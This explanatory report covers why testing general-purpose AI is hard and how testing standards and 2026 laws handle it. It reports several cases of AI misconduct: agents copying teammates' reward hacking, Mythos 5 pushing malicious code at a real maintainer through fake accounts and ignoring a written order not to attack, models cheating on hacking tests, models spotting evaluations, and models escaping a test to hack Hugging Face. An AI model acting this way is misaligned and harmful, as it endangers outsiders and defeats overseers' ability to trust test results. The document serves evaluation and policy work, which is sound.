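Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap quickly either, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was about 22 times the expected wait for the next failure, and after 130 failures it was about 70 times. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run. The problem is at least as bad for AI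 models, because developers often change them by further training, which can affect behaviour far removed from the fault they meant to fix.

Engineers normally fill such gaps with knowledge of the design. They make a beam thicker than it needs to be, keep the design simple, or change as little as possible from a version that has worked for years. Littlewood and Strigini thought these methods gave less reassurance about software, because a program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on one that looks almost the same. Software has no equivalent of a thicker beam, and in 1993 they concluded that nobody could demonstrate the extreme reliability that some critical software was supposed to have. A large AI model is neither simple nor a small change from an older design, and its developers cannot read its rules in the code, as programmers can with ordinary software.

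### Failures that come together

The 3/*p* rule assumes that the trials are independent, so that each one is a new chance for the model to fail. Road testing roughly meets this condition because traffic is different every day. A developer who needs 30 million trials of a general-purpose model will be tempted to repeat tests, and the repeats would not be independent.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 30,000 different tasks, a thousand times each. If the model handles a given task in much the same way every time, the repeats add almost nothing, and the developer has close to 30,000 independent trials. If the model passes them all, the developer can claim less than one failure in 10,000 tasks, which is a thousand times weaker than the claim that 30 million independent trials would support. Rewording the tasks helps only if the new wording could make the model fail in a new way.

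A developer might try to avoid the long test by having a second model check the first. If their failures were independent, two models that each miss a harmful act once in about 3,200 tasks would both miss it only once in about 10 million. Engineers hoped for the same benefit when they had separate teams write versions of a critical program. Littlewood and Strigini reported that this improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. Some inputs are hard, and one version's failure on an input makes it more likely that the other will fail there too. Two AI models that learned from much of the same text have even more in common than two separately written programs.

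Agents can also pass failures on to each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents, based on six leading models, could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate get away with it, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The exact rates are specific to Vaid's tasks, in which an automated check decided what passed. Still, a developer that tests its agents one at a time could accurately measure a low rate of cheating, and a customer that runs hundreds of them together could see a far higher one.

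### Models that notice the test

Tests also have to resemble real use. A car behaves the same way in a test as on the road unless someone programs it not to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. A model can detect that it is being tested without being programmed to do so.

The clearest evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.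 AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was part of the simulation. To test whether better information would have stopped the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with simulated tools. The model continued from a summary of its earlier work, which the researchers had edited to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With 16 such edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When the researchers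 also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three runs out of 25. A tester who had only interviewed Mythos 5 about right and wrong would have predicted its behaviour badly.

The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

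| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
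| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's successors to Mythos 5 behave better or are better at recognising a test. The problem seemed solved in the newer models, but they also considered the possibility of a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The zero for GPT-5.5 is also doubtful, because the model mostly stopped because an attack looked difficult and might go further where one was easy.

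The error can also go in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra correctly concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have made some of its attacks because it believed nobody could get hurt. The researchers still recommend taking bad conduct in a simulation seriously. That seems right, because Mythos 5 was just as ready to call a real person simulated. A model's failures in such tests are therefore more informative than its passes.

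Some passes are not evidence of ability. The US standards agency NIST describes agents that solved a test by finding information that would not be available in the situation the test was imitating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% excluding passes that involved cheating. Strict warnings greatly reduced cheating but did not end it, and four models cheated more after a warning. If a model looked up the answer during a test, its pass does not show an investigator whether it could break into a company's network.

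### Users who look for weaknesses

Anyone relying on a failure rate also assumes that situations arise more or less by chance. A few pranksters might put a traffic cone on a driverless taxi, but most drivers try to avoid hitting it. People who want something forbidden from an AI model, however, choose their words to get it and try another wording when one fails.

In November 2026 Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of 26 models. They sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of these succeeded. Only 1,179 of the participants broke at least one model. The success rate was 0.3% against the hardest model to break and 11.4% against the easiest.

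Even a 0.3% failure rate gives little protection against a patient attacker. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts. But attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from what failed and copy what worked for others. The important measure is how often the model fails against people who are trying hard, and that rate rises when somebody publishes a method that works.

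*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) argues that fixed tests give a false sense of security because they use attacks chosen in advance, and the developer can train the model to resist those specific attacks. A competition with prizes imitates real attackers better, but it lasts only a couple of weeks, while real attackers have no time limit.

### Tests that go out of date

Carmakers can use a crash test for decades, but ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles, was useful for measuring progress for about eight months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

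That score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. The setup includes how the model receives the puzzle and what it can keep in its notes, and customers build their own. A score of 70.3% or 100% therefore describes a model together with the software around it, and a customer with better software may get abilities that the tester never saw.

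AISI has had the same trouble with its cyber ranges, simulated company networks that test whether a model can hack. A model first beat a small, weakly defended range in April 2026. AISI then built harder ones, ending with Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" than it did. By the start of December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved it in every completed run.

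Once every leading model gets full marks on a test of ability, the test still proves that they can do the tasks in it, but it can no longer show which of them is more dangerous or how much further their abilities go.

### What can be tested well

Zero Energy also shows how much a test can establish. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) addresses one narrow question, whether a model can take over a network of this kind without human help. One genuine success is enough to answer yes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which implies, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on that network. A developer needs a huge number of trials, such as 30 million, only to show that its model will almost never do something.

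Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. The model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The finding is still useful, but it applies only to what the model can do in those conditions, much as a crash test result applies only to a certain barrier and speed. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to solve Zero Energy is weaker evidence, because the model might have done better with another setup.

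The objection from rare failures also depends on how rare the failures have to be. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that testing could support modest claims about reliability if the tests resembled real use. Gray Swan's estimate of how often Claude Opus 5.5 cheats has a 95% range of roughly 1% to 8%. That range is far too wide to support any claim about a failure rate of one in 10 million, but it is easily narrow enough to show that Opus 5.5 cheats less than a model that cheats in half its runs.

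The best counterargument is that the company deploying a model can add the limits that the developer left out. An airline could use a model only to rebook passengers after cancelled flights. Separate software would let the model search for seats, change bookings and issue refunds up to a fixed sum, and would block everything else. The airline could test the model on thousands of its own past requests and compare the results with those of its human clerks. If it could tolerate one wrong booking in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 trials without an error, which a computer could run in an afternoon. Restricting the model in this way is close to what a carmaker does when it defines an operational design domain.

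The limits have to be real barriers, not just instructions, because Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite a written order not to. The barriers also have to work. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it some. Passengers will still look for wording that gets them a free upgrade, so the airline needs to let people attack the system before it goes live.

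With those precautions, the airline can test its booking agent about as well as companies test other commercial software. The model's developer cannot do this for every customer, because it doesn't know what each of them will build. The airline also has to run the tests again if the developer replaces the model with a newer version.

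## Can a testing standard be written before the system exists?

The airline can test its booking agent because it already has the model and knows what job the model will do. The second premise of the argument about strong AI is that every testing standard depends on that knowledge. This premise fits how engineers usually work and how most safety law has developed, but it is harder to reconcile with the history of aviation, because regulators were writing standards for supersonic airliners years before one flew.

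### Why engineers start from a design

The US Federal Aviation Administration has to approve each new type of airliner. Under its guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, a manufacturer first defines a system, what it connects to and what it has to do, then works out how each function could fail and how serious that would be. Wheel brakes, for example, might not work on landing or might come on by themselves during take-off. Engineers can list both dangers because they know what brakes are for, and they decide what to test only after listing them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the same order throughout safety engineering, which always begins with the system and its setting.

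With general-purpose AI, that first step is difficult. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that companies in many industries reuse the same model and often train it further, which makes it hard to distinguish its developer from its users and to say where the system ends. Most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrower systems, before this problem arose. *Embodied AI* (2025) found a similar gap in the standards for robots, which are based on what today's robots can do and do not cover machines that reason and act entirely on their own.

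Setting a pass mark usually requires experience as well. An airline can decide to tolerate one wrong booking in 1,000 because it knows what a wrong booking costs. Nobody has such figures for a system that has never operated.

An early standard may also lock in the wrong measure, as NHTSA feared with self-driving cars. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards for models that might be capable enough to endanger the public. They suggested that regulators could at first identify these models by the amount of computing used to train them, but warned that this measure would need refining. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines these models by ability and sets no fixed computing threshold, because the boundary moves as models improve and as people give them more tools and permissions. A threshold in a formal standard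 would have been slow to correct, since international certification moves slowly compared with AI, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

### How railways, cars and drugs got their standards

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes a typical life cycle for safety standards. At first, companies try competing designs, keep their knowledge to themselves and understand the risks poorly, so there is little to agree on. Courts at this stage rely on expert witnesses and analogies with older machines. As designs settle, industry groups, insurers and regulators write down best practices, and lawyers start to cite them. Eventually, contracts, insurance policies and laws make some of these standards compulsory.

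American railway accidents were leading to lawsuits by the middle of the nineteenth century, when courts had no formal codes to consult. A trade association later developed standards for couplers and brakes, and federal laws began requiring such safety equipment in 1893. Cars had been on the road for decades before Congress passed the 1966 act that led to federal safety standards. A New York court heard a leading case about a mislabelled drug in 1852, but the main federal law on drug safety dates from 1938. It followed the deaths of more than 100 people who had taken a medicine that its maker had never tested for safety.

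Hurwitz and Lu find today's "standards-first" approach to AI historically unusual. Governments want formal standards before anyone agrees on the risks, the uses or the best practices, whereas standards in accident law have traditionally come after experience has built up. They attribute the change to regulators' anxiety and a sense that AI is too urgent to leave alone.

They also admit in a footnote that the general pattern is an intuition that could be studied further. Even if it holds, a late standard does not prove that an early one was impossible. Carmakers used to argue that seat belts and airbags were impractical or unnecessary, and injured people replied that the technology was available. If they were right, the obstacle was the manufacturers' resistance, and a regulator with enough political support could have acted sooner. The cycle also does not have to take decades. Wilhelm Röntgen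 demonstrated X-rays in 1895, American courts began to accept X-ray photographs as evidence in 1897, and surgeons were soon taking them in difficult cases, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### The dilemma of control

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general problem as the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One of his examples was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could predict the air pollution to come. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, says such effects are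 hard to predict partly because a young technology is still changing, and its effects become clear only once people use it widely.

Writers on AI policy now speak of an "evidence dilemma". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between acting too early, which may entrench policies that do not work, and waiting, which may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried that the technology would become hard to change, and the newer dilemma adds the risk that a bad rule could too.

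Both dilemmas are reasons against waiting as much as against acting early, so they only partly support premise 2. As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge advised people to keep other options open, prefer decisions they could correct and choose technologies that tolerate mistakes. He did not conclude that control was hopeless, and he allowed that experience with a class of similar technologies might be enough to avoid the biggest errors with a new one. California's 2025 law on advanced AI takes a related approach by requiring developers to disclose evidence that can inform later rules.

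*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. The timing assumption fits general-purpose AI poorly. Collingridge imagined an early period of ignorance and a late period of knowledge, but AI developers train each new model while millions of people are using the last one. Experience with one model can therefore be available in time for the next, if the two are similar enough.

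### Safety targets for an aircraft that had not flown

Staff at Britain's Air Registration Board were working on the safety of supersonic airliners by 1956, according to *Progress Towards Certification with Concorde* (1971). They formed a committee in early 1960, before Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde, and its work led to the two countries' joint standards for the aircraft. The FAA issued its own tentative standards in November 1965. A revised edition, the Flight Standards Service's *Tentative airworthiness standards for supersonic transports* (1969), was 207 pages long. The first supersonic airliner, the Soviet Tu-144, flew in December 1968, and Concorde followed in March 1969.

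The governments behind the supersonic project also set a safety target in advance: the aircraft should be at least as safe as the subsonic aircraft of its day. In *The Airworthiness of Supersonic Aircraft*, Black (1968) calculated that if safety kept improving at the current rate, the accident rate of subsonic airliners in the early 1970s would be 20% to 25% lower than when he was writing. Supersonic aircraft therefore had to aim for an improvement of at least 30%.

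The best-known number in aircraft safety has a similar origin. The FAA wants each kind of system failure that could destroy an airliner to be so rare that it happens no more than about once in a billion flying hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the reasoning. Roughly 10% of accidents came from faults in aircraft systems, which worked out at four for every 10 million flying hours. Regulators wanted to do better and chose a limit of one in 10 million, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 possible system failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the limit equally among them:

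10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

*Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, credits this approach to about three decades of experience after the Second World War. *AC 25.1309-1A*, the 1988 version of the FAA's guidance, also traces its numerical criteria to historical data. The accident rate came from real aircraft, but the figure of 100 was a convenient assumption. The FAA still uses the values that engineers derived for Concorde, and applies them to aircraft that did not exist at the time.

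This precedent supports half of premise 2. The numbers did come from experience, but with different aircraft. *The Airworthiness Certification of Concorde* (1971) notes that Concorde posed many new technical problems. The worst outcome was still a crash, though, and regulators knew a great deal about crashes. A new AI system may cause new kinds of harm, as well as familiar harms in new ways.

Nobody could have checked the target by counting Concorde's accidents. The 14 Concordes that entered airline service would have needed more than 80 years of non-stop flying to reach 10 million hours. Manufacturers rely mainly on analysis to show that they meet such targets, combining the known failure rates of parts. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates to combine. Even for aircraft, the FAA does not accept the calculation alone if experience shows that the failure can happen.

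Another FAA rule requires designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that the failure would not be catastrophic. Because the rule doesn't depend on failure rates, they can apply it to a part that nobody has invented yet.

Nuclear power also has numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that British regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year of plant operation as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These limits express how much danger people will accept, whatever the reactor's design. But the evidence that a new reactor meets them depends on its design, and engineers draw much of it from experience with similar pumps, valves and reactors.

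### Five kinds of standard

How much of a standard can come first depends on the kind of standard.

| Kind of standard | Can people write it in advance? | What does it leave blank? | Can an outsider say "pass" or "fail"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method with a threshold, such as a crash test | Yes, if they can describe the danger without knowing the design | Dangers that nobody has thought of | Yes |
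| Performance target, such as "at least as safe as subsonic aircraft" | Yes | How to prove that a product meets it | Only with enough data or a trusted method of analysis |
| Process standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | How safe the product has to be | Yes for the company's procedures, no for the product |
| Safety case | They can demand one, but its content depends on the system | The argument, the evidence and often the acceptable level of risk | Only by using judgement |
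| Conditional rule tied to a capability threshold | Yes, for abilities they can foresee | Whether the precautions will be enough | Yes, if a clear test exists for the ability |

Some tests can be written without knowing how the system will work. AISI could run its Zero Energy test on a model that works in a way nobody has yet imagined, because the test measures only whether the model can take over a company network. But the testers need to know about networks and break-ins, so the method works only for dangers that people already understand.

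Performance targets are easy to write but need a fixed point of comparison. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers variously compare a new model's risk with human performance, their own previous model, competitors' models or the state of the world at an earlier time. Comparing each model with the last can hide a steady rise in danger. If a developer accepts 10% more risk with every release because the increase looks small, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times the starting level.

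Process standards can be written earliest, because they apply to the company, not the system. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation should manage its AI work, including its objectives, responsibilities and expertise. An auditor can check whether a company follows the standard, but one that does could still release a dangerous model.

Early advice about process can remain useful, though. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers assess dangerous abilities, bring in outside experts, use the results to decide how to release a model, and keep monitoring it afterwards. In 2023 they judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities that could severely endanger the public. Two years later, several developers reported warning signs or said they could not rule out that their new models had crossed a danger threshold, according to the *International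 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The advice was still sensible by then, but it did not specify how thorough an assessment had to be, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of the models it covered was too imprecise for regulation.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. By then the country had been running nuclear power stations for nine years and had suffered a serious reactor fire at Windscale. In most industries, engineers begin the safety case during design and update it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues criticise recent work on AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that an airliner is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in tests is only part of the evidence.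 On this view, a developer should start its safety case before the system is finished.

A safety case can adapt to any design because it leaves so much open, which also makes it hard to judge. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn AI safety cases into fixed rules because they value this flexibility, but they also describe the lack of established AI standards as one of the biggest difficulties. A car engineer can take detailed safety requirements from an existing standard and show that the car meets them. An AI developer mostly has to invent both the requirements and the argument, so an assessor has little to compare them with. A safety case therefore needs some testing standards to support it and cannot replace them.

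A conditional rule relies on a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stated precautions when a model reaches it. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, its developer has to strengthen security, restrict the model's use and monitor it in real time. A developer can write this rule before any model has that ability.

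It may still be unclear whether a model has met the trigger, as it was for the developers who could not say whether theirs had. Developers also struggle to define the highest capability levels in advance, and one company's framework listed them as "not yet defined". Ziosi and colleagues add that a capability threshold is only a proxy for risk, because it measures what a model could do, while the likelihood of harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and what obstacles they face.

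### A draft standard for a system that can do any remote job

No known system can do every job a person could do from home with a computer, but somebody could start writing a testing standard for such a system now. In the draft below, underscores mark the parts that nobody yet has good grounds to fill in.

| Line | Draft wording | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Any AI system that can do 95% of the jobs on a published list of remote jobs as well as a competent employee | Yes |
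| 2. Permitted work | The customer lists the jobs, accounts and data that the system may use, and separate software blocks the rest | Yes |
| 3. Known hazards | Wrong payments, lost or leaked data, fraud, break-ins, help with weapons | Yes |
| 4. Other hazards | The developer searches for further hazards until ____ | No |
| 5. Stopping | An operator can cut off every copy within 60 seconds, with no failures in 3,000 trials | Yes |
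| 6. Ordinary mistakes | On past tasks from each job, the system makes no more serious mistakes than competent employees, who make ____ | Method yes, most numbers no |
| 7. Rare disasters | Fewer than one act causing over $100 million of damage in ____ hours of work, as shown by ____ | No |
| 8. Conduct outside tests | The system behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test, as shown by ____ | No |
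| 9. Dangerous abilities | If the system can take over a well-defended company network without help, the developer withholds it until its safeguards pass ____ | Trigger yes, safeguards partly |
| 10. Safety case | An independent assessor agrees that the remaining risk is below ____ | Procedure yes, limit no |
| 11. Records | The developer keeps a log of every action and reports serious harm within 72 hours | Yes |
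| 12. Expiry | Test results lapse when the developer changes the model, and the standard itself lapses after a year | Yes |

A committee could argue about the figures in the completed lines, but it could settle them without having the system. Line 1 describes what the system can do, so it applies to any design. A developer could try to avoid it by building a system that does only 94% of the jobs, the kind of manoeuvre Ziosi and colleagues warn about in classification schemes. Line 5 requires 3,000 trials, as in the airline's test, because the maximum failure rate it allows is one attempt in 1,000.

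The system's own abilities weaken lines 2 and 5. Remote jobs include network security, so this system could do the work of the people who maintain its barriers and its off switch. The FAA treats failures as a single failure if nobody can show that they are independent. By that definition, a system that misbehaves and also disables its off switch has failed once, and the FAA does not allow a single failure to lead to catastrophe. A committee could copy that rule into the draft today, but a developer might find it very hard to meet.

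Some of the blanks in line 6 could be filled before the system exists. Companies could start measuring how often competent bookkeepers, programmers and administrators make serious mistakes.

Line 7 is much harder, and borrowing the aviation figure would not help. If the standard allowed each kind of disaster once in a billion hours, a million copies of the system running around the clock would total about 8.8 billion hours a year, so each kind could happen about nine times a year. The aviation figure also assumes about 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, and nobody knows whether a system that can do any remote job has 100 or 10,000. The developer would also have difficulty proving that the system met the figure, because the 3/*p* rule requires 3 billion hours without a disaster. A million copies could complete those hours in about four months, but they would probably be at work in real companies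 by then.

Aguirre wants developers of the most capable systems to give extensive guarantees of safety and control before building them. Such guarantees would have to cover rare disasters and how a system behaves outside tests, which the draft does not yet address.

### Which parts can come first

Six of the twelve lines are ready, and an outsider could use them to pass or fail a developer. Premise 2 is therefore too strong. Before anyone has built the system, people can decide what a standard covers, limit what the system may do, require records, write tests for harms they already understand, and state how much risk they will accept. They cannot complete the list of hazards in advance or show that the system meets a limit on rare disasters. They may be able to set a well-founded pass mark for ordinary mistakes by basing it on human workers or an earlier system that does similar work.

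An earlier system is more useful to testers when the new one closely resembles it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that future models might need stricter standards, including avoiding large jumps in ability from one generation to the next. A developer that followed this advice would give testers a recent predecessor to learn from, much as subsonic jets informed the standards for Concorde. A developer that went in one step from a booking agent to a system that can do any remote job would leave testers with little relevant experience, and they would have to complete the missing parts of the standard after the system's release.

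## What must developers test under the rules of 2026?

Although no such standard had been finished by December 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws on testing the most capable general-purpose models, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Under almost all of these rules, the developer must look for serious dangers but decides for itself how much danger is too much.

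### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Most of its duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping someone's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The definition does not cover a chatbot whose bad advice kills one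 patient.

Each large developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, and what precautions it then takes. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

SB 53 requires testing but doesn't specify a test or a threshold. One developer could treat a model as dangerous once it helps one in 20 novices complete a simulated weapons task, while another could wait until it helps one in two. Both could comply if they published their thresholds and kept to them.

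Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company classed as large, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Violations include hiding a serious incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework.

The last of these gives developers an incentive to keep their frameworks vague. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that helps more than 1% of novices, while its rival promises only to "weigh the results carefully". Each then releases a model that helps 3%. The first has broken its framework and can be fined, but the second has probably not violated this part of the law.

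The case for SB 53 is that regulators don't yet know enough to do better. Singer and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify". The companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives the state some means of checking it. Singer and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models. One of their report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but its argument is much the same as the one the legislature gave when it passed the law.

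SB 53 leaves room for a real testing standard. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If someone wrote a good standard, every large developer would have to explain publicly how it was responding.

### New York and Illinois

New York briefly had a stricter law. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amended version, signed in March 2026, removed the prohibition. It also removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit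 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

The prohibition set no numerical threshold either, so a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. But it applied to the model itself. A developer that tested honestly, found a grave danger, published the finding and released the model anyway would have broken the original law. It may comply with the amended law if its framework allows the release.

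The rest of the amended law closely follows California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident rather than 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", a phrase missing from California's text. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), these could include further reporting requirements, so the office may be able to require more information about tests even if it cannot set a pass mark.

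Illinois brought back the audit requirement in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it is the first state law to make frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

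The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its text before final passage, has sensible rules on auditor independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents and must have access to people who understand the safety of frontier models.

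The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. An auditor could therefore report that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but would have no clear basis for failing a developer whose test was too easy.

### The first year of SB 53

In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of California's SB 53, a law it had once opposed (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

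State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it a mistake that the law did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Part of the reason for the gap is that loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage will usually fall outside the law. A report published on release also comes too late if the model does its damage during testing. The framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, but the developer decides how.

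Failures to publish promised risk assessments are easier to police. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. The attorney general needs no technical standard to check such an accusation, because his staff can compare the company's promises with its website.

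In November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) shows that the state is also relying on public nuisance, a much older legal idea that covers unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares, such as the use of a road or a river. SB 53 does not list the safeguards a developer owes other people while it is still testing, and the court may have to decide what they are.

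### The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates testing more directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

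The "standardised protocols" that the Act requires are hard to find, so the European Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, but those that don't follow it must show compliance some other way. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

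The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Testers must try about as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would, and must allow for the possibility that the model is deceiving them. These requirements address two of the main weaknesses in tests of general-purpose models: real users hunt for flaws, and models can recognise a test. In most cases the developer must also bring in outside evaluators.

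The developer then compares the results with risk tiers it has defined in measurable terms, and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule, except where a company has put one in its own framework. The code still lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, but the developer must justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

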